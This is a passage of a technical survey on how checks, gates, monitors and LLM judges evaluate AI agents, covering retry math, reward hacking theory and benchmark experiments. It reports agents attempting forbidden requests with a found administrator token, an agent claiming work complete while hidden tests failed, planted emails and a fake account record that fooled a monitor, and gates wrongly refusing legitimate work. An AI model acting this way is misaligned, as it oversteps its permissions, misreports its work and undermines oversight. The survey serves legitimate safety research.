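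Because tasks differ in difficulty, a result that passes the check on a later attempt is less likely to be right than one that passes on the first. Stroebl and colleagues model this with values they observed for Llama 3.1 8B. They treat 58% of tasks as easy, with each attempt succeeding 87% of the time, and the rest as hard, with each attempt succeeding 13% of the time. The check passes every right solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. A pass on the first attempt is then right 84% of the time. A rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard, so a pass on the second attempt is right only 58% of the time, and a pass on the third 42%. If a wrong result does as much harm as a right one does good, the agent should give up after two rejected attempts. If it does ten times as much harm, the agent shouldn't try at all. In their tests on HumanEval, when a wrong result did four times as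 much harm as a right one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models.

Iyengar's paper, which builds on this work, reports that the share of wrong HumanEval programs that passed the original tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models' passing programs are wrong more often, because Iyengar's percentages are shares of wrong programs and theirs are shares of passing programs. Suppose the weak model solves 10% of tasks and the strong one 90%, and right programs always pass. With 1.5% and 31% as the values of b, the formula gives 88% right among the weak model's passing programs and 97% among the strong model's. The strong model's wrong programs pass more often, but it writes far fewer of them. A developer who switches to a better model can't assume that the old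 value of b still holds.

A check can also hurt when there is no second attempt. In Iyengar's data on agents fixing software issues, a single attempt solved 32.5% of issues. Discarding the fixes that an LLM judge rated below 0.5 reduced this to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct ones. Whether this is worse overall again depends on how much harm a wrong fix does. Iyengar recommends measuring the error rates on a small labelled sample before choosing a model, a number of attempts and a threshold. Plans made this way came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule he tested fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one case.

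These formulas treat attempts at the same task as independent, but an agent that reads the reason for a refusal can use it to correct its mistake, which raises p, or to find wording that gets the same mistake through, which raises b. Retrying also requires that a failed attempt has no lasting effect. The shop's agent can retry a call that a gate refused, but not a refund that an evaluator rejected after the money had moved.

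Some systems generate several attempts and keep the one with the highest score, instead of the first that passes. With many attempts, the result depends on what gets the very highest scores. On MATH-500, selecting by one combined score gave the right answer 86% to 93% of the time, much more often than selection by judges. On GPQA, it gave the right answer about 43% of the time, less often than a single judge call.

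### Verdicts as training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes the kinds of attempts that score well more frequent. If the score is a check's verdict, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the model also learns from the check's errors.

Consider first a check whose error rates are the same for every kind of behaviour. An agent that succeeds with probability q has the expected score

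aq + b(1 − q) = b + (a − b)q

Suppose the check fails 5% of correct attempts and passes 5% of incorrect ones, so that a = 0.95 and b = 0.05. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time scores 0.59, and one that succeeds 70% of the time scores 0.68. The gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.09, but the better agent still scores higher. This is true whenever a is greater than b, which means the two error rates sum to less than one. If they sum to one, all agents score the same, and if they sum to more than one, the ranking reverses.

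Noise of this kind mainly adds time. When a check errs 40% of the time in each direction, the gap between the two agents shrinks to 0.02, and a developer needs roughly 25 times as many attempts to detect it. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) similarly found that, in training, noise mostly slows learning if a − b is positive, but more computing power doesn't help if a − b is zero or negative. It also found that wrongly passing bad work often does more damage than wrongly failing good work, even when a − b is the same.

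Experiments only partly support the formula. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards. With 50% reversed, it learned nothing, as the formula predicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, even though a − b is still 0.4 there. Random errors can also lower the final result when the training budget is fixed or when there is a penalty for moving far from the original model.

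The ranking can be wrong when the error rate depends on what the agent does. Suppose one behaviour passes the check 90% of the time without achieving anything. It scores 0.90, while the honest agent scores 0.59. The honest agent would have to succeed more than 94% of the time to score higher. Removing all the random errors would only raise its score to 0.60.

An audit before training could easily miss this. If the exploit makes up one in 1,000 of the wrong attempts, it raises the measured rate at which wrong work passes from 5% to 5.09%. Training then makes the exploit more common because it scores well, so the error rate measured beforehand does little to predict the rate afterwards. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the harm depends less on how often a check errs than on whether the model can find and repeat the error. They also note that many current methods train a model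 by comparing each attempt with others at the same task. For these methods, there is not yet a theory of errors that depend on the response to match the theory of random errors.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyzes idealized training, in small continuous steps, against a fixed check that passes all correct work and some incorrect work. Such training can only raise the pass rate. But correct results become less common whenever the share of wrong results among the passes grows enough to outweigh the increase in passes. For example, if the pass rate rises from 60% to 70% while the wrong share of passes grows from 5% to 25%, correct results fall from 57% to 52.5% of all attempts.

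The developer can't tell from the scores whether some passing answers are wrong. Moya and colleagues compare a case where every passing answer is right with one where some are wrong. If the check gives the same verdicts in both, training runs identically and leaves the same record. Any alarm based only on that record must therefore go off equally often in both cases, and no correction based only on it can guarantee fewer wrong passes without also reducing correct work.

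The proof assumes that nothing outside the check reveals what is correct. A person who knows the subject and reads some of the answers adds this missing information. The paper's remedy similarly audits a sample of passing answers to establish whether each is really correct. In its tests, including one with a language model, a correction built from such audits reduced wrong passes and increased correct answers.

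### Hackable proxies

The general tendency is known as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart's 1975 paper on British monetary policy: a measure tends to become a worse guide once people optimize for it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition of when this can happen. They compare a true reward, which captures what the designer wants, with a proxy reward, which the system is trained on. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, and J(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average, with later rewards usually counting for less. The pair of rewards is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

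J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Moving from π to π′ improves the score but worsens the real result. For example, the honest agent above scores 0.59 and has a true success rate of 60%, while the exploit scores 0.90 and never succeeds.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, so it is hackable. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom isn't hackable as long as the robot cleans each room completely or not at all, because the kitchen can't outweigh a difference in the rooms that count.

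That changes if the robot may act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic 90% of the time. Their proxy values are 1 and 0.9, but their true values are 1 and 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the normal case. Their first theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state, the action and possibly the next state. The set of policies must contain an open set. Roughly, some policy in the set must be able to vary slightly in every direction without leaving it. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

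This is because a policy's total reward is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. If two such sums rank policies differently, they increase in different directions, so some small change in behaviour will raise one and lower the other.

Considering only good policies doesn't avoid the problem, because the theorem still applies to the set of all policies that score within a fixed margin of the best. It also applies to policies that are almost but not entirely deterministic. Small changes aren't possible in a finite set of policies, however. A second theorem shows that for any true reward on a finite set, there is an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently without treating them all alike, provided at least two of them behave differently. The deterministic policies in a finite environment form a finite set.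 The second theorem shows only that a safe proxy exists, so a designer may still choose a plausible proxy that is hackable.

Language models usually choose their words at random, so the first theorem seems closer to their situation. It doesn't apply directly, because a network of a given size can represent only some policies, and those need not contain an open set. Skalse and colleagues give an example of an infinite set that contains no open set but has an unhackable proxy, and another where their candidate proxy fails. Removing a tool that an exploit needs would stop that exploit, but the theorem would then apply to the remaining actions.

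The definition is also strict. A proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, even if training would never find that pair, and the theorem doesn't give the probability that it will. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition counts policies with a low proxy score and an excellent true result, although such outcomes are unlikely. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change. They still conclude that designers have to prevent hacking by limiting the available policies or the amount of optimization, or by not optimizing a reward at all.

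*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what a developer would notice. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some starting policy, and hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy gives a worse true reward than that policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as less strict than the earlier definition. Suppose the shop's agent refunds the right order 60% of the time before training. The policy that scores best on the shop's check is right 75% of the time, and another policy that scores lower is right 80% of the time. The check is hackable under the 2022 definition because it ranks these two policies in the wrong order. Under the 2024 definition there is no hacking, because training against the check still improved the agent.

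## Experiments with checks before and during action

Controlled experiments can measure the error rates that the calculations above assumed, because the experimenter knows which actions are right. Some experiments test a check on a fixed set of actions with no agent running, which shows how often the check errs but not what an agent would do after a refusal. Others return the check's verdicts to a working agent and count how many tasks the agent completes.

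### Commands and edits with a known right result

Silent failures are hard to count because they produce no error. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) therefore defines the correct effect of each action before any software carries it out. A trial is a success if the action has the intended effect, a clean failure if it has no effect and the agent would receive an error, and a silent failure if it has some other effect without any error.

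Althoubi tested a verifier that checks whether a shell command's program exists, whether the shell can parse the command, and whether each option appears in the tool's help text. Checking a command typically takes 2.55 milliseconds. The test used 9,930 commands for 482 installed tools. A fifth were valid commands from a collection that people maintain. Althoubi made the rest by damaging commands in four ways, in equal numbers: naming a program that doesn't exist, breaking the syntax, adding a long option the tool doesn't have, or adding a short one it doesn't have.

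The command `grep -rn --colour pat` searches files for "pat" and highlights the matches. The program exists, the shell can parse the line, and grep's list of options includes `-r` and `-n`. But the verifier may have failed to extract `--colour`, an alternative spelling of `--color`, from the help text. If it treats every unlisted option as an error, it rejects a valid command. In the gate that Althoubi proposes, a missing program or broken syntax blocks the command, while an unknown option only produces a warning and the command still runs.

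Together the three checks caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and raised false alarms on 10.0% of the valid ones. The program and syntax checks alone caught half of the invalid commands with no false alarms. All 198 false alarms came from real options missing from the verifier's lists.

The "half" result follows from the experiment's design, because half of the invalid commands had exactly the two defects that these checks detect. A real agent may make a different mix of mistakes. The paper says the tests that confirmed the damage were independent of the verifier, but both use the same programs, `which` and `bash -n`. The false alarm rate is more informative because people wrote the valid commands. Even the exact checks could raise some false alarms in a live session, because `which` doesn't detect aliases or shell functions.

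Code edits fail silently much more easily. An agent might read a file and decide to replace lines 40 to 52, but another program adds a line near the top before the edit arrives. The old line 39 is now line 40, so the edit deletes it, and the old line 52 survives below the new text. The editing tool still reports success. If the agent had quoted the text it wanted to replace, the tool would have found it one line further down and replaced it correctly. If that text had changed in the meantime, the tool would have found no match and returned an error.

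Althoubi tested this on 640 edits to 224 Python files, after shifting lines or changing the indentation. The table gives the results for edits to a single place.

| How the edit identifies its target | Correct | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quoted text | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quoted text, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Quoted text, approximate match | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Line numbers, after a shift | 0% | 99.1% |

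Approximate matching looks like the best option for edits to a single place, but its silent failures rise to 39% when an edit changes several places at once. Edits that target a function by name are also unreliable, hitting the wrong function 12.7% of the time in unchanged files because some files contain two functions with the same name.

Althoubi's own tool, Robust-Apply, refuses an edit that quotes too little text. It accepts an exact match only if there is just one, and an approximate match only if its similarity is at least 0.90 and exceeds that of the next-best match by at least 0.20. Otherwise it returns an error. It failed silently once in 8,320 trials. But this strictness meant that it correctly applied only 51% of single edits to changed files, compared with 98% for approximate matching.

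Both checks can abstain when the evidence is unclear, but their defaults are opposite. The command verifier lets a command run if it has no option list for the tool, while Robust-Apply refuses an edit if it can't determine the location. These defaults make sense because an unknown option often produces an error message, while an edit in the wrong place produces no warning. A designer who adds abstention therefore has to decide which error the agent could recover from.

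A test can also understate how many errors a verifier misses by abstaining. When the verifier let through options with one dash and several letters, its false alarms fell from 10.0% to 7.0% without any loss of detection. But none of the damaged commands contained an invalid option of that form, so the test could not have shown a loss.

Althoubi assumes that the agent makes mistakes but isn't gaming the check, and that the software does exactly what the check approved. The checks don't judge whether the agent's intended change is a good one, so an agent that wanted to delete the wrong directory could do so with a valid command. No agent received a verdict in these tests, and the only real model output was 42 commands and nine edits from a Claude model, all of them valid. The tests don't show how often the constructed failures occur in practice or whether agents repair them after a refusal.

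### When the record has changed

A harness can keep an agent from acting on outdated information by refusing any write to a record that has changed since the agent read it. This also blocks harmless actions, such as refunding order 4102 after an employee has only added a note to it.

In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared three guards on 16 infrastructure operations, such as restarting a job or granting a role. In one example, an agent has read that a data snapshot passed validation and wants to promote it to active use. The snapshot's record is at version 17. Another program makes a change just before the agent's write.

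| Change before the write | Guard on any change in the system | Guard on the record's version | Guard on the safety conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation now fails (version 18) | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| An audit counter goes up (version 18) | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| Monitoring software writes a note elsewhere (still version 17) | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

The researchers ran the operations on a real PostgreSQL database and timed the competing change to fall between the agent's read and its write. Without a guard, 45.5% of the scripted decisions led to an unsafe write. A separate check just before the write did not help, because the change came after the check. All three guards in the table reduced that rate to zero. But among 1,600 harmless changes, the guard on any change blocked the action every time and the version guard blocked it 80% of the time, while the guard on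 safety conditions never did. The 80% depends on the researchers' mix of changes, because the version guard blocks whenever the version number has changed. The desired result was safely in place at the end of 74% of decisions with the guard on safety conditions, 38% with the version guard and 29% with the guard on any change.

The condition guard keeps its advantage only if someone has listed all the conditions. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards missing from the list, such as an expired approval or a file that another job had just started to use. The condition guard let every one through in all 20 trials. The version guard stopped the three that changed the record. A crude guard therefore catches some dangers that nobody thought of, but it also refuses many actions needlessly.

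Adding the missing condition to a check doesn't always make the action safe. For the file in use, the researchers added a check for references from other jobs. It worked if the reference was already in the database, but when another program was writing the reference at the same moment, all 100 deletions still went through. Requiring the deletion and the write to take the same lock first made the deletion safe.

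The source of the version number also matters. In a replay of 3,456 actions proposed by three small language models, a version guard that relied on the number in the model's proposal allowed unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions. Phi-4-mini wrote a different number from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals. If it wrote 18, for example, and a dangerous change had just moved the record to version 18, the check passed. The guard allowed no unsafe writes when it used the number the harness had recorded.

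Zheng and colleagues also returned refusals to four models in situations where trying again could not be safe. The content of the refusal message made a large difference.

| What the model learned after the refusal | Share of refusals after which it tried again |
|---|---|
| The version had changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the record | 48.2% |
| The version had changed, with the current record | 26.6% |
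| A precondition had failed, with the current record | 5.2% |
| Which condition had failed, with the value found | 1.6% |

The guard would have stopped these retries too, so they wasted time rather than causing harm. The models were small (3 to 8 billion parameters), and Llama-3.2-3B accounted for much of the difference, falling from 96.5% to 4.6%.

### Blocking bad writes can raise task success

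Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that a gate made an airline's customer-service agent more successful. They used the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers and a database. The agent has a written policy, but the airline's tools carry out any well-formed call, even one that the policy forbids. Of the failures the researchers observed, 78% left the database in the wrong state without any tool error.

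In one experiment, four gates, each a short program, read the database before a write. They blocked cancelling a reservation that wasn't eligible for cancellation, changing the number of passengers, breaking the baggage rules, and changing a record that the agent hadn't read. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, adding the gates raised the number of successful runs from 74 of 250 (29.6%) to 105 (42.0%). A repetition with three times as many runs gave nearly the same increase, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks that the agent would complete in five runs out of five rose from 8% to 26%.

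The gates help by blocking forbidden writes before they change the database. If a customer asks for a cancellation that the policy rules out, an ungated agent may cancel the reservation. The final database is then wrong, so the benchmark counts the task as failed however well the agent handles the rest of the conversation. A gate leaves the reservation unchanged and returns a reason, and the agent can then decline or look for a permitted alternative. In one task where the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation, gated agents succeeded in all 16 runs, while ungated ones succeeded in at most one of 16.

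Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a gate refused something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks, success rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. Two thirds of the runs on the 26 tasks still failed, so preventing the wrong write was often not enough. In one task, the agent repeatedly triggered the same refusal without finding a permitted plan, and it failed all five times.

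Reddy and colleagues compared every refusal with the benchmark's reference solution. All 161 refusals by the cancellation gate were right, but 40 of the 42 by the baggage gate blocked a write that the reference solution includes. Both gates are deterministic programs with no language model in them. A deterministic gate can therefore still be inaccurate, though its faults are easier to find because it fails the same way every time.

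A gate adds little if the tool already enforces the rule. In τ²-bench's retail tasks, where the tools reject forbidden calls, success was 62.5% without gates and 57.8% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. One gate had a programming error that blocked corrected retries, which explains much of the drop. On the airline tasks, gates still raised the success rate of a stronger model, GPT-5.2, from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that test.

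Part of the gain may come from the explanation rather than the refusal. Reddy and colleagues did not compare refusals with and without explanations, and Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that the wording could matter a good deal. Reddy and colleagues also wrote the gates from the same policy and tested them on the same 50 tasks, with none held out.

### A rules file and an enforced gate

Developers often write rules for a coding agent in a text file that it reads when it starts work. A permission gate works whether or not the agent follows those rules. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) set out to compare the two after publishing the hypotheses and analysis code.

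Four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model) worked on small software projects with no rules file, a one-page rules file, or a neutral file of similar length. All except Gemini CLI also faced four temptations. These were a forbidden older route to a service that had just refused a request, a destructive administrator command with a usable access token nearby, a planted instruction to send a token to another address, and a recommendation to install an invented software package. Dhuri switched off the agents' own permission prompts. For the three temptations that involved web requests, a gate between the agent and a simulated service refused and logged forbidden requests.

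OpenCode was the only agent to attempt forbidden requests behind the gate. It did so in five of the 90 steps, three without the rules file and two with it. The gate blocked all 11 requests and returned an error that named the gate. OpenCode made one forbidden request in each of four steps and seven in the fifth, where it tried different request types and an administrator token from a backup file, then reported that the gate had blocked it.

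The formal result on whether the file reduces such attempts is "no verdict", because the published plan required at least 20 observations for a verdict and each group had only 15 runs per temptation. Dhuri had also planned to run the groups with and without the rules file both behind the gate and without it, but a mistake in the script always put these groups behind the gate. The experiment therefore can't show how often the agents would have broken the rules if only the file had been there to stop them.

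Forbidden requests reached the simulated service in 7 of the 45 ungated runs with the neutral file, or 16%. Even if a rules file cut that rate in half, an experiment would need about 250 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Dhuri wrote the list of forbidden requests to match the temptations, so the gate's perfect record shows only that such a gate works when a developer can list the boundaries in advance.

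There is one hint that the rules file influenced behaviour. In all five runs without the file, OpenCode used the access token it had found. In the five runs with the file, it tried to use the token in only one, and the gate blocked the request.

The file also had an unintended effect. It required some requests to carry a key that prevents the same operation from running twice, and it required agents to implement exactly what each task asked. Codex CLI applied the key requirement to tasks that didn't mention it, and its pass rate on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. In 11 of 36 steps, its own tests passed and it reported the work complete, but fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. The other three agents' pass rates changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. The hidden tests follow Dhuri's reading of two conflicting rules, so Codex CLI's reading is defensible, but the case shows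 that an agent can obey a written rule and still produce the wrong result.

### What a monitor sees across several calls

Some violations consist of calls that are each harmless on their own. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* gives an example from AgentDojo's banking tasks. In two recorded runs, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the inbox contains an invoice, and the supplier's account number also appears among the past transactions. In the attacked run, the inbox contains a planted email requesting payment to an account that appears nowhere else. A rule that inspects only the transfer can't distinguish the two runs unless it has a list of approved accounts. A monitor can record every account that the transaction lookup returned and raise an alarm when the agent pays any other account.

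The researchers replayed recorded runs through such monitors, so no agent received a monitor's verdict. They started with five generic rules that require approval before broad classes of action, such as making payments and deleting or sending data. These rules fired on 71.8% of the 483 STAC attack chains and 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o. They also fired on 29.3% of the harmless AgentDojo runs (36 of 123).

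Because AgentDojo's recordings contain no approvals, the generic rules only recognized risky types of action, and a list of keywords would have given the same results. Where the rules caught more attacks, they therefore also raised more false alarms. In banking, they caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also fired on 79.2% of harmless runs, since both the legitimate tasks and the attacks involve moving money. In travel, they caught 16.5% of successful attacks and fired on 11.1% of harmless runs.

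Rules that use the history gave up some coverage for fewer false alarms. The table compares them with the corresponding generic rule.

| Rule | Successful attacks detected | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any payment without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Payment to an account not seen in earlier records | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Any outgoing message or shared data without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% |
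| Email to an address not seen in the user's directory | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The banking figures rest on only 25 harmless runs. When the researchers pooled 700 harmless banking runs from many models, the account rule removed 75 false alarms and added none. The improvement is therefore real, but it is still far from enough for automatic blocking. If one run in 1,000 contained a successful attack, only about three in 1,000 alarms from the account rule would be correct.

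A monitor that relies on history must also check where that history came from. The researchers planted one line in the agent's inputs, formatted like an account record, that named the attacker's account. This made the monitor accept the account in 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged. They then changed the rule to count an account as known only if it came from a lookup the agent had made. The planted line stopped working, and detection and false alarms did not change. The two rules give identical results on recordings where no attacker targets the monitor, so an ordinary test would not show which one a developer has.

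In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a generic rule fired before the final harmful call, early enough to prevent harm. In another 17.7%, it fired at that call, so the harness could prevent harm only by holding the call until the monitor finished. The replay can't show whether an agent would give up, find another route or abandon its legitimate task after being blocked.

### Correcting an agent in mid-run

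*Interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), a system from Microsoft Research and three universities, gives an agent its verdicts while the agent is still working. A language model turns a written policy into small programs that each check one rule. During a run, the software extracts the values these programs need, and each program returns true, false or unknown, much like the three-valued monitors described earlier. After a violation, the system discards what the agent has written since that point, adds an explanation and lets the agent continue. Calls that change data have to wait for the verdict. After five failed corrections, the system gives no answer.

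This raised Qwen3-30B's success rate on τ²-bench's telecom tasks from 32% to 88%, but the policy accounted for a small part of the gain.

| Checks in use | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 32.2% |
| Rules from the written policy | 42.1% |
| Plus rules added after studying some runs | 71.1% |
| Plus a list of calls the task should need | 87.7% |

One of the added rules required the agent to add exactly 2 GB of data to a customer's plan, although the policy allowed at most 2 GB. The rule matches the benchmark's expected answers more closely than the policy does, and a company would have no such answers to learn from. In these runs the agent had the customer's information from the start. In runs where the agent had to get that information from a simulated customer, success rose from 24.6% to 55.3%.

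Vague policies also limit how well the checks work. On a safety benchmark with vaguer rules, such as not calling tools before obtaining the necessary information, the policy checks raised the safety score from 48.8% to 58.3%. But they blocked some legitimate calls, and the agent became less helpful on tasks it could have completed safely.

Lara and Sharma's *Introducing Interwhen*, a short presentation of the system, uses the rule that a refund must go to the original payment method. If the agent tries to refund the wrong card, the check rejects the call and the agent corrects it. The lamp refund would have passed this check, because the money for order 4139 went back to the card that paid for it.

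Bhat and colleagues also worked out when corrections help. In their model, a run that complies with the rules breaks one at the next step with probability δ, and a run that has broken one recovers by itself with probability γ. Feedback repairs a real violation with probability φ_fix. After a false alarm, a compliant run stays compliant with probability φ_safe. They prove that the monitor never lowers the chance of compliance, for a run of any length, if

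1 − δ ≥ γ, φ_fix ≥ γ, and either there are no false alarms or φ_safe ≥ 1 − δ

In words, a compliant run must be at least as likely to stay compliant as a broken one is to recover. Feedback must repair errors at least as often as the agent would by itself, and a false alarm must not disturb a good run. None of these conditions is guaranteed. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents recovered without help from 54.8% of 1,202 errors in desktop tasks and from 32.8% of 201 errors in web tasks. A correct alarm may therefore be unnecessary, because the agent might have recovered by itself.

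An experiment with programming agents shows how much false alarms can disrupt runs that are going well. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor called LivePlan. It uses fixed rules to detect patterns in an agent's work, such as repeating an action, spending seven steps in the same phase or submitting a fix without testing it. If a rule fires, a stronger language model suggests the next step. The researchers compared this with asking the same model for comments every five steps. The table shows the share of issues solved on the Python part of SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software issues.

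| Agent's model | No adviser | Adviser every five steps | Adviser when a rule fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 28.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 26.1% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.5% | 58.0% |

Much of the gain over working alone may come from the stronger model's help. Both advised versions had that help, and they differed mainly in how many solved issues they lost. Across the three models, agents advised every five steps solved 99 issues that they had failed to solve alone, but failed 44 that they had solved alone. With rule-triggered advice, they gained 92 and lost 11. Some of these gains and losses are due to chance, because an agent's runs differ even without intervention.

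In one failed run, the agent had just opened the file with the bug when the regular adviser wrongly concluded that the agent hadn't found it. The agent followed the advice and kept exploring for five more steps. In nearly all of the rule-triggered version's 11 losses, Liu and colleagues judged the advice correct, but the agent failed to carry it out. In one case, the adviser named all five parts of the correct fix. The agent made some of the changes, later reversed one it thought was a mistake, and submitted an incomplete fix.

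A monitor needs a policy for agents that don't respond to correction. Interwhen gives no answer after five failures. LivePlan blocks serious deviations, such as submitting without testing, up to five times in a row and then lets the action through. Giving no answer makes sense when the agent would otherwise issue a refund that breaks a company rule, but a programming habit that is often bad and sometimes harmless can be let through, particularly if tests will follow.

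*Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (openJiuwen team, 2026) describes a harness for desktop tasks that limits repeated failures. If the same call fails in the same way three times, the harness advises the agent to try something else, and after six failures it refuses the call. Removing this rule together with four other aids lowered the score by about six percentage points on 93 tasks, so the rule's own effect is unknown. The harness also reports to the agent whether each action went through and shows it the resulting window. Removing these reports lowered the score from 49 out of 49 to 47 in a single run, and the team could not trace either lost point to a missing check.

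Stopping a failing run early can be worthwhile even if the agent learns nothing from it. *Learn then Bet* (2026) trained a monitor on complete recordings of a small coding agent, then used it on unfinished runs. Its interventions cut the text the model had to process by 34% and raised the precision of the agent's output from 18.3% to 21.6%. The false alarm rate was 13.6%, which may be acceptable when a false alarm only interrupts a repeatable attempt at a bug fix.

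## Experiments with evaluators of finished tasks

An evaluator of finished tasks needs a way to decide whether a result is right, which software testers call a test oracle. Benchmarks come with recorded answers, but a live service usually has none, a difficulty testers call the oracle problem. Many services therefore rely on an LLM judge and assume it would mostly agree with a recorded answer if there were one.

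### Gold states, tests and judges

The most exact evaluator compares the final state with a gold state, which is the state the benchmark's author recorded as correct. For the lamp refund, the gold state would contain a refund of order 4102 and no other change, so a refund of order 4139 would fail. Any good solution that the author didn't foresee would also fail, such as store credit that the customer had agreed to.

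Executable tests run the agent's result and check how it behaves. They suit code, because many different programs can be correct, but they catch only faults in the behavior they exercise. An LLM judge needs neither a recorded answer nor tests, so it can be used on any conversation. Its verdict depends on what the transcript shows and on the model's own criteria for success.

Some evaluators combine these methods. *ARE* (2025), from researchers at Meta, describes one for agents that use simulated phone apps. It matches each change the agent made with a change on a recorded list of correct changes. Identifiers have to match exactly, and an LLM judge mainly compares free text, such as the body of an email. On 450 runs that people had labelled, this evaluator agreed with them 98% of the time. When the same LLM judged whole runs at once, it agreed with them only 72% of the time, and almost half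 of the runs it passed were failures. The better result depends on having the recorded list and on each task having only one acceptable set of changes, so an agent that sends the right message through the wrong chat app fails.

### A cancelled reservation

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested whether an LLM judge can replace a gold state. Two agents, one based on GPT-4.1 and the other on the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, worked on 90 airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench. Each agent attempted every task three times under each of four gate settings, for a total of 2,160 episodes (complete customer conversations).

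In one episode, a customer asks the airline's agent to cancel a reservation, and the agent cancels it even though the policy doesn't allow this. No error appears, because a cancellation tool may check only that the reservation exists, as Reddy and colleagues point out. The episode fails gold-state scoring because the reservation should still be active. But the conversation ends politely, and the LLM judge passes the episode.

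Im also used a second version of the judge that received the written policy, as well as a simple rule that involves no language model. The rule checks whether the task called for a database change and whether the agent made one. In this episode the task called for no change but the agent made one, so the rule classifies it as a forbidden write, which Im calls "premature commitment".

The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, assessed every episode twice and gave the same verdict both times on 98.2% of them. It agreed with gold-state scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that failed gold-state scoring.

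The first figure measures reliability, which is whether repeated measurements give the same result. A reliable judge may still lack validity, meaning that it doesn't measure what it is meant to measure. Im's judge passed about 96% of all episodes. A program that passed every episode without reading it would agree with itself 100% of the time and with gold-state scoring 53.4% of the time, so the judge's consistency is almost no evidence that its verdicts are right.

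### Comparing the evaluators with people

Gold-state scoring can also be wrong, so Im needed an independent standard. Two people labelled 120 of the episodes without seeing the gold answers or any evaluator's verdict. They judged whether the agent had handled the task correctly, followed the policy, and been right to make or withhold a change.

Im weighted this sample to represent all 2,160 episodes. Gold-state scoring agreed with the people 81.8% of the time on whether the agent had handled the task correctly, compared with 76.6% for the rule and 58.4% for the judge. Calling every task correct would have agreed with them 56.8% of the time. The judge wrongly passed 39.9% of all episodes and wrongly failed 1.8%, while gold-state scoring wrongly passed 7.0% and wrongly failed 11.2%.

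The sample contained 11 forbidden writes that the people confirmed. The judge passed all 11, with or without the policy, and the rule caught all 11. The rule's result is less impressive than it looks, because Im counted an episode among the 11 only if the agent had made a change the task didn't call for, which is what the rule detects.

A fairer test is the 53 episodes in which the people thought the agent was wrong to make or withhold a change. Gold-state scoring caught 40 of these, the rule 24 and the judge 8. In 25 of the 29 that the rule missed, a change was due and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. The rule would also miss the error in the lamp refund, because a refund was due and the agent issued one.

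The rule also needs somebody to record in advance whether a request calls for a change. Im suggests that a live service could do this for each type of request. But an airline should grant some cancellations and refuse others, so knowing the type of request would not have settled the case above.

### Stronger judges, with and without the policy

The judge in the main experiment was a small model that saw shortened versions of long transcripts. Im therefore repeated the test on the 120 labelled episodes, giving complete transcripts to two stronger judges, GPT-4.1 and the newer reasoning model GPT-5.6 Sol.

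| Evaluator | Agreement with people on task correctness | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 61.5% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.7% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 61.5% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
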